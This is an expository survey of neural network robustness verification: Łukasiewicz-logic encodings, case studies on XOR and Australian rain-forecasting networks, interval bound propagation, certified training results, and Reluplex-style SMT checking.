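The usual method for generating random problems in ordinary logic produces easy ones in Łukasiewicz logic. It joins a few variables or negated variables by "or" into a clause, then requires many such clauses to hold at once. With ⊕ as the "or", giving every variable the value 1/2 satisfies every clause that has at least two parts. Only clauses with a single part cause difficulty, and their consequences are quick to work out. *Maximizing the Number of Satisfied L-clauses* (2018) notes that satisfiability for this form takes linear time. It also points out that not every Łukasiewicz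 formula has an equivalent in this form, which is why Castro's generator nests negations inside the formulas.

Random problems of the harder kind show a phase transition: as the number of constraints per variable grows, the proportion of satisfiable problems falls rapidly from almost all to almost none. The hardest problems lie in this transition. With fewer constraints per variable, a solver soon finds a solution, and with more, it soon finds a contradiction. In Castro's tests, the transition occurred at 20 to 30 variables for 100 constraints, or roughly three to five constraints per variable. Preto also looked for it in his thesis, using random instances with 100 variables and between 20 and 780 constraints.

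Something similar probably happens with robustness as ε varies. If ε is far below the largest value the network tolerates, loose bounds may be enough for a proof. If it is far above that value, there are many counterexamples. The difficult cases should be those near that value, and a user who wants the best possible guarantee has to resolve them. Random formulas can't confirm this, because they lack the layered structure of a network.

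According to Preto and Finger, *Benchmarking Łukasiewicz logic solvers with properties of neural networks* (Preto, Manyà and Finger, 2023) studied how satisfiability solvers and theorem provers behave on the reachability and robustness encodings. These formulas are a more relevant test than random ones because the two copies of the network in a robustness entailment have identical weights and differ only in their inputs. A solver that treats the copies as unrelated formulas may have to repeat much of its work.

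### Approximate answers

Because exact proofs can be very long, Preto and Finger suggest approximate logics as an alternative for verification, such as their own framework in *Polyhedral semantics and the tractable approximation of Łukasiewicz infinitely-valued logic* (2025). "Tractable" here means solvable in polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, no tractable method can settle every entailment correctly, so users need to know which answers they can rely on.

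Some approximations include every possible valuation along with some impossible ones. If such an approximation contains no counterexample, none exists, and a proof of this is a certificate. If it does contain one, the counterexample may be spurious. For example, the relaxation of the MILP gives an output of 0 for the example network at (1/2, 1/2), but the network actually outputs 1. That counterexample is spurious, but the network may still fail on another input, so the question remains open.

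If an approximation considers only some of the real valuations, such as those with denominator 20, every counterexample it finds is an adversarial example. However, like any other attack, it cannot certify a network.

For certification, then, the approximation may include too many valuations but never too few, so failing to find a proof does not show that the network is not robust. If such a method certified the example network at ε = 1/10 but not at 0.12, the guarantee at 1/10 would be valid, and the failure at 0.12 would reflect only the limits of the method, since the network is robust up to 1/8. An exact solver could settle the remaining values of ε, or a closer approximation could raise the certified bound.

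## Verification trials on small trained networks

Two published trials cover every step, from translating a trained network to deciding whether it is robust. One network computes exclusive or (XOR) from two inputs, and the other forecasts rain in Australia from four inputs. Both trials list the network's linear pieces, because the polynomial-size translation did not yet exist, and check the entailment with an SMT-based solver.

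### The XOR network

Lobo and colleagues trained a network on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. They evaluated the network, which accepts any two numbers between 0 and 1, at 250 random points and fitted a piecewise linear function to the results. Fitting needs no access to the weights, so it also works for networks with curved activation functions, which have no exact formula in Łukasiewicz logic.

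The fit uses dynamic programming, a technique that builds the solution to a problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. Put the points in some order, and let err(i, j) be the squared error of the best linear function for points i to j. The lowest cost of covering the first j points is then

OPT(j) = minimum over i ≤ j of OPT(i − 1) + err(i, j) + C,

where C is a fixed charge for each piece. A higher charge gives fewer pieces and a looser fit. With 250 points there are only 31,375 values of err to compute, so the calculation is quick.

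The result depends heavily on the order of the points, because each piece covers a run of consecutive points. Lobo and colleagues first sorted the points by x1, which makes every piece a vertical strip of the square. A function like |x1 − x2| forms a V across such a strip, which no plane can fit. The algorithm therefore produced as many pieces as it could, each covering the minimum number of points needed to define a plane. If that number was three, there were about 83 strips. The solver could not handle the resulting formulas.

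Sorting by x1 − x2 turned the strips into bands parallel to the diagonal and gave just three pieces. Lobo and colleagues chose this order because they already knew what the function looked like.

The pieces leave gaps, since no sampled points lie between the last point of one band and the first point of the next. Two triangles fill each gap, so three bands need four triangles. Each triangle carries the linear function that matches the neighbouring pieces at its corners. Along a shared edge, both functions are linear and agree at the two ends, so they agree on the whole edge and the fitted function is continuous. In higher dimensions, simplices replace triangles and their number grows exponentially, with at least 1,175 needed to cover a seven-dimensional cube. *A study on linear piece wise approximation of Neural Networks* (Pevidor, 2022), an undergraduate thesis on the same trial, acknowledges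 that the workarounds relied on knowing the function in advance and on its low dimension.

The solver found that the fitted function reaches each of the outputs 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Because the function is continuous, it also reaches every value in between. With the threshold at 3/4, the robustness entailment held for ε = 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, and failed for 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.5. The largest ε for which the entailment holds is therefore at least 0.25 and below 0.3.

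This is surprisingly high. The simplest continuous function that agrees with XOR on all four pairs of bits is |x1 − x2|, the negation of the example network, and it tolerates only 1/8 with the same threshold. The fitted function must fall much more gently between 3/4 and 1/2. The trained network may also fall this gently, or the fit may have smoothed out a steeper drop. We cannot tell which from the verdicts alone, because they apply only to the fitted function.

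### From the fitted function to the network

Lobo and colleagues did not prove a bound on the fitting error. Least squares keeps the total error small at the 250 sampled points, but the network's output could still fall below 1/2 between them. The certificate at ε = 0.25 therefore does not yet apply to the network.

An error bound would close this gap, as with the rounding errors in the translation. Suppose the network f and the fitted function g differ by at most δ at every input, and let π be the original threshold. Then f is robust if g passes the test with π − δ in the premise and 1/2 + δ in the conclusion. Only the constants in the entailment change. For π = 3/4 and δ = 1/20, the threshold premise becomes 7/10 → φ and the conclusion 11/20 → φ′.

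Rounding errors are tiny, but a fitting error can eliminate the margin. With π = 3/4, the two thresholds meet at 5/8 when δ = 1/8. The fitted XOR function passes through 5/8 as it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the test then fails for every positive ε.

A failed test is also weaker evidence than before. A counterexample for g is certain to be one for f only if g(x) ≥ π + δ and g(x′) < 1/2 − δ. If g is |x1 − x2| and δ is 0.05, for example, the network is certainly robust for ε up to 0.075 and certainly not robust for ε above 0.175, but its robustness is undetermined in between. Running the network on the solver's counterexample may settle such a case, since the two inputs might also be a counterexample for f.

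Proving a value for δ is harder. It can be done by sampling if both functions have a known limit on their slope. Suppose that neither function's output changes by more than L times the largest change in any input coordinate, that every input is within r of some sample in each coordinate, and that the error at the samples is at most η. Then the error at any input is at most η + 2Lr.

For |x1 − x2|, L is 2. A regular 16 × 16 grid has 256 points, about as many as in the trial, and puts every input within 1/32 of a sample. If L is also 2 for the network, the bound is η + 1/8. Even a perfect fit at the samples would then leave no margin, and random points cover the square less evenly than a grid. Reducing the term 2Lr to 0.01 requires a 200 × 200 grid, or 40,000 points. With four inputs, the same spacing requires 1.6 billion points.

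Pevidor suggests another method that avoids sampling, although he did not try it. The method replaces each curved activation function with a piecewise linear approximation and keeps the network's structure. In a network with one hidden layer, if each approximated activation is off by at most η and the absolute values of the output weights add up to W, the output neuron's total input is off by at most Wη. This bound holds for every input of any dimension. For deeper networks, one can track the error layer by layer, though it may grow.

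ReLU–TId networks need neither method, because they have an exact translation. In their 2026 overview, Preto and Finger describe approximation as "still little-explored" and think it could be used to shorten the lists of regions for ReLU–TId networks and to represent other architectures in logic.

### The rain network

The rain network is in the exact class, so its results need no correction for fitting error. *Proving properties of binary classification neural networks via Łukasiewicz logic* presents the case study, but the figures below come from the earlier account in Preto's 2021 thesis.

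The network uses today's rainfall, the humidity at 3 p.m., the air pressure at 9 a.m. and whether it rained today to predict whether it will rain tomorrow. The first three inputs are scaled so that the lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and the last input is either 0 or 1. Preto trained the network on about ten years of daily observations from several Australian cities. The network has one hidden layer of four ReLU neurons and a TId output, which gives 3·2⁴ = 48 combinations of neuron states. He listed all 48 regions and confirmed by exhaustive search that the list has the lattice property.

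A binary search over thresholds found the network's highest output to be 275/512, or about 0.537, to within 1/1024. If the output is read as the probability of rain, it therefore never exceeds 54% for any weather data, which testing on past days could not have proved.

Preto then searched for the largest tolerated ε in steps of 1/32. Each value in the table passed the check, and the next multiple of 1/32 failed.

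| Threshold | Largest ε that passed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 1/32 |
| 0.53 | 1/32 |
| 17/32 (about 0.531) | 1/32 |
| 275/512 (about 0.537) | 1/16 |

These guarantees are narrow. All positive decisions have outputs between 0.5 and about 0.538, so a threshold of 0.52 excludes more than half of that range. The bound of 1/16 covers only inputs whose output is within about 0.001 of the maximum.

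How much a change of 1/32 matters depends on the input. If humidity in the training data ranges from 0 to 100%, a change of 1/32 is about three percentage points. Rainfall is scaled by the wettest day on record, so if that day had 320 mm, the same ε allows a change of 10 mm, the difference between a dry day and a wet one. The encoding could handle this better without extra premises, because it already has a separate premise Pᵢ → αZ(1/β) for each input, and each premise can have its own bound.

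The definition of robustness does not suit the yes-or-no input. With ε = 1/32, the entailment covers inputs in which "rained today" has the value 0.03, which never occurs. It leaves out days when someone failed to record rain, because that error changes the value by 1. Adding the premise X4 ∨ ¬X4 would restrict the input to 0 and 1, and adding X4′ ↔ X4 would keep it fixed. Either premise would only remove cases, so the tolerated ε could rise but not fall.

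### Why the checks took up to two months

Translating the rain network took less than a second, but the robustness checks took up to two months on a shared machine with 12 processors. Preto attributes the slow checks to the lack of suitable techniques for deciding entailment in Łukasiewicz logic.

The problem is small enough to solve by brute force. The original input lies in one of 48 regions and the changed input in another, which makes 2,304 pairs. Within a pair, both outputs are linear, so a linear program with eight variables finds the network's lowest output on the changed input, among inputs that are within ε of each other and meet the threshold. The network is robust if every minimum is at least 1/2. Checking all the pairs should take seconds, since the translation solved about as many linear programs, with four variables each, in a fraction of a second.

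Much of the two months must then have come from the formulas and how the solver handled them. The formula for the network is a maximum of 48 minima, each over as many as 48 linear pieces, so it can contain 2,304 occurrences of the pieces, and the entailment includes it twice. The solver has to distinguish cases at every maximum and minimum, although the network itself has only four ReLUs and one truncation. The translation lists the regions first and then writes them as nested minima and maxima. The resulting formula no longer makes explicit that only one region applies at a time, so the solver has to work this out again.

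Checking pairs of regions is a useful baseline for judging whether a logical method saves time on a given network. It is not a general solution, because the number of regions can grow exponentially.

### What trials of this size can show

A certificate depends on the translator, the encoding and the solver all being correct. Errors in any of them are easier to notice on small networks, where the answer is known in advance. Lobo and colleagues could compare their verdicts with the graph of the function, and the results matched their expectations. Preto had also tested his translator on 11,990 randomly generated functions, comparing the values of the formula and the function at 100 random inputs for each. He notes that such tests provide evidence of correctness but do not prove it.

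Neither trial gives any reason to expect the method to work on larger networks. Checking a network with four hidden neurons took up to two months, while the method of Athavale and colleagues verified a related global property for networks with 500. The comparison is rough because the definitions, solvers and machines differ, but the gap is far too large for a faster computer to close.

The polynomial-size translation removes the list of regions, which was one cause of the delay. No published trial appears to have used it to decide robustness, and Preto and Finger leave testing solvers on its formulas to future work.

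The rain network would be an obvious first test, since its results and running time are already known. Shorter formulas alone may not be enough. The network has 25 weights and biases, and if each is a fraction with a ten-digit binary numerator and denominator, the doubling formulas could contain about 500 strong disjunctions. A solver that treats each disjunction as a case distinction would again face far more cases than the network has neurons. Passing the fractions to the solver's arithmetic part as ordinary numbers would avoid this, leaving few case distinctions beyond the four ReLUs and the truncation in each copy.

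## Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids the case distinctions that made the rain network slow to check. For each neuron, layer by layer, it computes an interval that contains every value the neuron can take when the inputs lie in a given box. If the whole output interval lies on one side of the threshold, the network makes the same decision for every input in the box. This takes about as long as running the network twice, so IBP works even on networks with more than a million neurons. However, the intervals are often too wide to certify a network even when it is robust.

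### The rules for each layer

For local robustness, the box contains every input within ε of the data point, so each input xᵢ has an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ]. A neuron's total, b + w1x1 + … + wnxn, is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lower ends and the inputs with negative weights are at their upper ends. This gives two rules:

- lowest total: b, plus wᵢlᵢ for every positive weight, plus wᵢuᵢ for every negative weight
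- highest total: b, plus wᵢuᵢ for every positive weight, plus wᵢlᵢ for every negative weight

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same reasoning applies to TId.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses an equivalent form that stores the centre and radius of each interval. A neuron's new centre is its total when every input is at the centre of its interval, and its new radius is the sum of |wᵢ|rᵢ, where rᵢ is the radius for input i. Each layer then needs two matrix multiplications instead of four, so computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two passes through the network.

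IBP is sound, assuming exact arithmetic, because each rule gives an interval that contains every possible value. It is incomplete because the rules treat a neuron's inputs as if they could vary independently. The network's own inputs do vary independently, so the intervals in the first hidden layer are exact. But neurons in that layer share inputs, so their outputs do not vary independently, and later intervals can be too wide. Because the radius rule uses absolute values, uncertainty never cancels. If a layer has ten inputs with weights of 1 or −1, the radius grows tenfold, even if the inputs' real effects offset each other.

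### What IBP misses on the example network

If each input can vary by ε around (1/2, 1/2), the rules give these intervals for the example network:

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 | [−2ε, 2ε] | [−2ε, 2ε] |
| Each hidden neuron | [0, 2ε] | [0, 2ε] |
| Output f | [1 − 4ε, 1] | [1 − 2ε, 1] |

IBP certifies the positive decision if 1 − 4ε is at least 1/2, that is, up to ε = 1/8. The decision holds up to ε = 1/4, so IBP is inconclusive for values between 1/8 and 1/4.

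Both hidden intervals are exact, so the loss of precision occurs in the output neuron. Its lower bound is the value it would have if both hidden neurons output 2ε at once. But for any given input, at most one of them is above 0, so this combination never occurs.

The loss disappears if one of the neurons is inactive throughout the box. Let d be the distance |x1 − x2| at the data point. Away from the edges of the square, the lower bound is 1 − max(d + 2ε, 4ε), while the true minimum is 1 − d − 2ε. These are equal when 2ε ≤ d. At (0.6, 0.5), the bound is exact up to ε = 0.05, and IBP certifies the decision up to ε = 1/8, while the true limit is 1/5. When d is at least 1/4, IBP certifies every change that leaves the decision the same. It does worst at the inputs farthest from the decision boundary, where large boxes contain both inputs with x1 > x2 and inputs with x1 < x2.

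### The triangle relaxation

A more precise method keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its total. Suppose the total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU over this range has two straight parts that meet at 0. The smallest convex region containing it is a triangle:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here h is the neuron's output. The last inequality bounds h above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). IBP replaces the triangle with a rectangle, in which h can be anything from 0 to u whatever the value of z.

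Around (1/2, 1/2), l is −2ε and u is 2ε. With z = x1 − x2, the upper sides of the two triangles are

h1 ≤ (z + 2ε)/2 and h2 ≤ (−z + 2ε)/2.

Adding them cancels z and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε, so the output is at least 1 − 2ε, which is the true minimum. For this network, the triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum on every box of inputs.

The triangles are only as tight as the bounds l and u. The MILP relaxation described earlier gave a much looser bound at (1/2, 1/2) because it effectively used l = −1 and u = 1 for both differences. Computing l and u with IBP beforehand removes this error. The final bound then comes from solving a linear program or, with less computation, from passing linear bounds through the layers. In deeper networks the triangles also lose precision because they treat each neuron separately, so a complete verifier has to split the remaining cases.

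### Evaluating formulas on intervals

The connectives of Łukasiewicz logic have interval rules of the same kind. If φ has a value in [l, u] and ψ has a value in [l′, u′], then:

- ¬φ has a value in [1 − u, 1 − l]
- φ ⊕ ψ has a value in [min(1, l + l′), min(1, u + u′)]
- φ ∧ ψ has a value in [min(l, l′), min(u, u′)]

The rules for ¬ and ⊕ are the IBP rules for a TId neuron with suitable weights, so evaluating a formula on intervals is IBP on the network that the formula describes. The result is exact if each variable occurs only once. Otherwise, it has the same weakness as IBP, which treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent.

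Equivalent formulas can therefore give different intervals. When X1 and X2 each lie within ε of 1/2, both X1 ⊖ X2 and X2 ⊖ X1 have the interval [0, 2ε], so ¬((X1 ⊖ X2) ⊕ (X2 ⊖ X1)) has the lower bound 1 − 4ε. In the equivalent formula (X1 → X2) ∧ (X2 → X1), each implication has the interval [1 − 2ε, 1], so the conjunction has the lower bound 1 − 2ε, which is exact. The first bound is looser because strong disjunction (⊕) adds the two deviations, while ∧ keeps only the larger one.

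The improvement depends on treating ∧ as a single operation. If we write ∧ out in terms of ¬ and ⊕, one of the implications occurs twice, and the lower bound falls back to 1 − 4ε. The equivalent formula (X1 → X2) ⊙ (X2 → X1) also gives 1 − 4ε. We can therefore use the axioms of the logic to rewrite a formula with loose intervals as one with tight intervals, but we cannot tell from them which rewriting will help.

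Minima of truncated linear functions are easy to bound from below. The lowest value of a minimum over a box is the smallest of the lowest values of its parts, and the interval rules compute those values exactly if each part is a single neuron. Maxima are harder because their parts may reach their lowest values at different inputs, so the min-max method described earlier needs a linear program for each maximum.

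Logical Neural Networks, which Ryan Riegel, Alexander Gray and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2020, also work with truth intervals, storing a lower and an upper bound for every formula. An upward pass computes a formula's bounds from the bounds on its parts, as in the rules above, and a downward pass uses a formula's known value to limit the values of its parts. For instance, if X → Y has the value 1 and X is at least 0.7, then Y is at least 0.7.

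### The scaling constants of the logical twin

The constants M that scale the hidden neurons in the polynomial-size translation are also interval bounds. Preto and Finger compute each one from weights already multiplied by the constants Mⱼ of the earlier neurons. In terms of the original weights,

M = max(0, b + the sum of wⱼMⱼ over the positive weights).

The IBP rule for the highest output gives the same number if each earlier neuron has the interval [0, Mⱼ], because positive weights then contribute wⱼMⱼ and negative weights, which multiply the lower end, contribute 0. Applying this layer by layer shows that every M is an IBP upper bound for the box of all inputs, with every hidden lower bound set to 0.

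Keeping the true lower bounds would sometimes give smaller constants. Suppose one neuron computes h = ReLU(x + 1/2) and the next computes ReLU(1 − h). The scaling rule gives M = 1 for the second neuron, but IBP keeps the interval [1/2, 3/2] for h and gives an upper bound of 1/2, which is the true maximum.

For local robustness, intervals could also shorten the formulas. With ε = 0.05 around (0.6, 0.5), x2 − x1 lies between −0.2 and 0, so the second hidden neuron always outputs 0. The side formula H2 ↔ (X2 ⊖ X1) can then be replaced by ¬H2, which has no case distinction. This replacement is valid only if the premises restrict the input to the box, as they do in the local robustness entailment.

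### Why the global property does not fit into one box

For the example network with the threshold at 3/4, the global property applies to inputs in a diagonal band around the line x1 = x2, which is not a box. The smallest box that contains the band is the whole square, where the output ranges from 0 to 1, so one IBP pass over it certifies nothing. Passing the premise down through the formula, as Logical Neural Networks do, doesn't help either, because x1 and x2 can each still be anything from 0 to 1 when they differ by at most 1/4.

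IBP works if we cut the square into small boxes. For each box, it first finds an upper bound on the output. If this is below 3/4, the premise fails everywhere in the box and we can skip the box. Otherwise we widen the box by ε on every side and check that the lower bound is at least 1/2. If each box has half-width r before widening, this certifies the example network up to ε = 1/8 − 2r. A grid of 32 × 32 boxes gives 3/32, and finer grids come as close as we like to the true bound of 1/8. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The same grid for the four inputs of the rain network would have more than a million boxes, and no such grid is feasible for images.

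Intervals can also bound the differences between the two runs instead of their values. If each input changes by at most ε, then x1 − x2 changes by at most 2ε, and so does each hidden neuron, because ReLU never magnifies a change. The output changes by at most 4ε, so an output of at least 3/4 stays at or above 1/2 if ε ≤ 1/16. This method needs only one pass and covers every input, but the ε it certifies is half the true bound. Counting variable occurrences in ¬((X1 ⊖ X2) ⊕ (X2 ⊖ X1)) gave the same figure, because both calculations add up the largest possible changes and ignore cancellation.

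### How tight interval bounds can be

The loss at (1/2, 1/2) occurs in every network with one hidden layer that computes this function, whatever its weights. Along the straight line from the corner (1/2 − ε, 1/2 + ε) of the box through the centre to the opposite corner, the output rises by 2ε up to the centre and then falls by 2ε. Each hidden neuron's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises along this line. The contributions that never fall must together gain at least 2ε before the centre, and those that never rise must together lose at least 2ε after it. IBP takes the lowest value of every contribution, so it subtracts both amounts, at least 4ε in total, from the output at the centre. The IBP lower bound is therefore at most 1 − 4ε, unless that is below 0.

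With a second hidden layer, IBP can certify the decision all the way to 1/4. Let d now stand for x1 − x2, with its sign. The following network also computes 1 − |x1 − x2|:

TId(ReLU(1/2 − ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d)) + ReLU(1/2 − ReLU(d − 1/2) − ReLU(−d − 1/2)))

The first term falls from 1/2 to 0 as the difference between the inputs grows from 0 to 1/2, and the second starts to fall only when the difference exceeds 1/2. If the inputs differ by at most 1/2 throughout a box, the second term is exactly 1/2, so the lower bound is at least 1/2 however loose the bound on the first term is. IBP therefore certifies every positive decision of this network for every ε at which the decision is robust. Using k terms of height 1/k instead of two terms of height 1/2 keeps the error below 1/k on every box.

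Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a box and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function within the tolerance and whose interval bounds on every smaller box are within the tolerance of the function's true range. The theorem does not guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it.

The guarantee "within the tolerance" cannot be strengthened to "exactly". Suppose a ReLU network with any number of layers computes the example function, and a box around (1/2, 1/2) is so small that a hidden neuron's interval contains 0 only if its weighted sum is exactly 0 at the centre. Then each neuron's interval extends below its central value by at least the sum of its falls from the centre to the two opposite corners, and above it by at least the sum of its rises. This holds for the inputs, and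 both weighted sums and ReLU preserve it. Since the output falls by 2ε towards each corner, its lower bound is again at most 1 − 4ε. Extra layers only shrink the boxes on which this happens. In the two-term network above, it happens up to ε = 1/8.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev published more general limits in 2021. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They also proved that for any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, at least 2 apart, that no network with one hidden layer can classify with interval-certified robustness at that radius. These limits are compatible with the 2020 theorem. In that theorem, the network is chosen for a given tolerance, whereas in the three-point result, the specification is chosen for a given network.

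### Training a network to have tight bounds

Since the same function can have loose or tight interval bounds, training can aim for tight ones. Researchers had already tried this when Gowal and colleagues took it up in 2018, but training was unstable. Their method runs IBP on each training image and builds the worst outputs that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The training loss is

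κ · (loss on the real outputs) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst outputs).

Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. Then κ gradually falls to 1/2 while ε rises to its target. Gowal and colleagues found that ε had to increase gradually. They also merge the last layer with the comparison between classes, so that shared terms cancel. For example, if two classes have outputs 3h and 2h, with h between 0 and 1, separate intervals allow the first output to be as much as 2 below the second, but their difference is h, which is never negative.

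The results were better than those of more precise methods that require more computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the verified error at ε = 0.3 fell from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. Verified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the verifier cannot rule out an adversarial example. Training a small network took 3.5 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for another method with tighter bounds.

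The networks also became easy to verify with IBP itself. The 8.05% figure came from a MILP solver, and IBP alone gave 8.21%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 2/255, the verified error was 49.98% with the solver and 55.88% with IBP.

Training with IBP lowers accuracy on unaltered images because keeping the bounds tight limits what the network can learn. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the IBP-trained network misclassified 84.04% of unaltered images, while an ordinary network misclassified 48.84%. The IBP-trained network's verified error at ε = 1/255 was 93.87%.

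Surprisingly, training on looser bounds works better than training on tighter ones. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and harder to optimise. A tighter bound can therefore be more accurate for a fixed network but worse for training.

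### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods combine IBP with adversarial training, which trains on the worst inputs that an attack finds. SABR runs IBP on a smaller box around such an input instead of the full box. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, uses a teacher network that has already had adversarial training. It replaces the adversarial loss with one that pushes the new network's output on an adversarial example towards the teacher's output on the original image. None of these losses bounds the worst case during training, but that does not weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

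Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the classification. The table compares AD-CERT with plain IBP training, whose results come from a 2025 benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

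| Dataset | ε | IBP: standard | IBP: certified | AD-CERT: standard | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.87% | 98.26% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The digit task is close to solved, but certified accuracy on the photographs is still low. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the best network of Gowal and colleagues had a certified accuracy of about 32% in 2018, so ReLU networks have gained less than four percentage points in eight years. SortNet, which replaces ordinary neurons with ones that compute distances, reaches 40.39% in this setting but does worse than AD-CERT in the other four settings.

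Melis and colleagues obtained these percentages by trying IBP first and passing the images it could not certify to stronger verifiers, ending with a complete one. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, verification took about three days, compared with about seven hours for training. A complete verifier can still be too slow on a network that is not suited to verification. The adversarially trained teacher for this setting classified 72.41% of images correctly under a strong attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

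Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that a single pair of accuracies is a poor basis for ranking methods, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched automatically for the best combinations of the two that each method can achieve. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the methods differed only modestly, and plain IBP was among the best when standard accuracy had priority. It had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because its users had given too little weight to the loss on the real outputs. For smaller ε on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly ahead.

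Many published figures are also too optimistic. According to Kaulen and colleagues, researchers commonly choose the training settings that give the best results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose the settings, every method did worse on the test set. They also found that cutting the complete verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change their CIFAR-10 rankings. The shorter limit reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP with ε = 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours.

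Some of the remaining differences are no larger than the variation caused by training from different random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Over three seeds on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy with a spread of 0.15 points, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90 points. The 0.73-point gap between the averages is smaller than the spread of MTL-IBP.

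Without certified training, the seed can matter far more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks with ordinary training until each reached a standard accuracy of 99.4%. They then tried to certify 100 images per network at ε = 0.007 and succeeded for 54.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The verifier had five minutes per image, so some of this variation may reflect how hard the networks were to verify rather than how robust they were. AD-CERT's MNIST network reached a certified accuracy of 98.53% at an ε about 14 times as large.

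## SMT-based certification with Reluplex and Marabou

IBP is inconclusive for the example network at (1/2, 1/2) when ε = 1/5. An SMT-based verifier settles this case by combining the network's equations with the claim that an adversarial example exists. If the resulting constraints are unsatisfiable, the network is robust at that point.

### The query for the example network

Let z1 and z2 be the totals of the two hidden neurons, h1 and h2 their outputs, and y the network's output. For ε = 1/5, the query has three parts:

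- the input box: x1 and x2 lie between 0.3 and 0.7
- the network: z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = x2 − x1, h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2), y = 1 − h1 − h2
- the negated property: y < 1/2

The truncation at the output can be left out, because TId(y) is below 1/2 exactly when y is.

Only the two ReLUs are not linear. Fixing each one as active (z ≥ 0 and h = z) or inactive (z ≤ 0 and h = 0) leaves four sets of linear constraints:

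| First ReLU | Second ReLU | What follows | ε = 1/5 | ε = 3/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x1 = x2, so y = 1 | no solution | no solution |
| active | active | x1 = x2, so y = 1 | no solution | no solution |
| active | inactive | x1 − x2 must exceed 1/2 | no solution | (0.8, 0.2), y = 0.4 |
| inactive | active | x2 − x1 must exceed 1/2 | no solution | (0.2, 0.8), y = 0.4 |

At ε = 1/5, the inputs can differ by at most 0.4, so the query is unsatisfiable and the decision is robust. At ε = 3/10, they can differ by 0.6, and the solver returns an adversarial example.

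The basic simplex method, which many verifiers build on, does not handle strict inequalities, so a verifier can replace y < 1/2 with y ≤ 1/2. An "unsatisfiable" result then still proves robustness, but a solution may be a false alarm. For example, at ε = 1/4 the only solutions are (0.75, 0.25) and its mirror image, where the output is exactly 1/2 and the decision is still positive.

### How Reluplex postpones the case distinctions

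When users described each ReLU as an either/or choice, general SMT solvers had to go through the activation patterns one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that even dedicated tools could then handle only very small networks, such as one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their algorithm delays each choice as long as possible.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex assigns each variable a value that satisfies the equations but may lie outside the variable's bounds. It repairs these violations one at a time by changing other variables. If no such change can correct a violation, the constraints have no solution. Reluplex stores each ReLU as the pair z and h, lets the pair temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs these violations along with the out-of-bounds values.

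For example, suppose ε = 3/10 and the search for an output of at most 0.4 starts at x1 = x2 = 0.5, where both hidden neurons are 0 and y = 1.

1. The output is too high. Raising h1 to 0.6 brings y down to 0.4.
2. The first ReLU now has z1 = 0 and h1 = 0.6, which is wrong. Raising z1 to 0.6 repairs it but pushes x1 up to 1.1.
3. The limit for x1 is 0.8. Lowering x1 to 0.8 and x2 to 0.2 keeps their difference at 0.6.

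The second ReLU has z2 = −0.6 and h2 = 0, which satisfies h2 = max(0, z2), so the search ends at (0.8, 0.2) without any case splits.

At ε = 1/5, repairs alone can repeat forever, because every repair of one constraint breaks another. Reluplex then splits on a ReLU, treating its active and inactive states as separate problems. One split is enough here, leaving two cases instead of the four in the table. If the first ReLU is active, x1 is at least x2, so the second outputs 0 and y is at least 0.6. If the first is inactive, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 0.4, so y is again at least 0.6.

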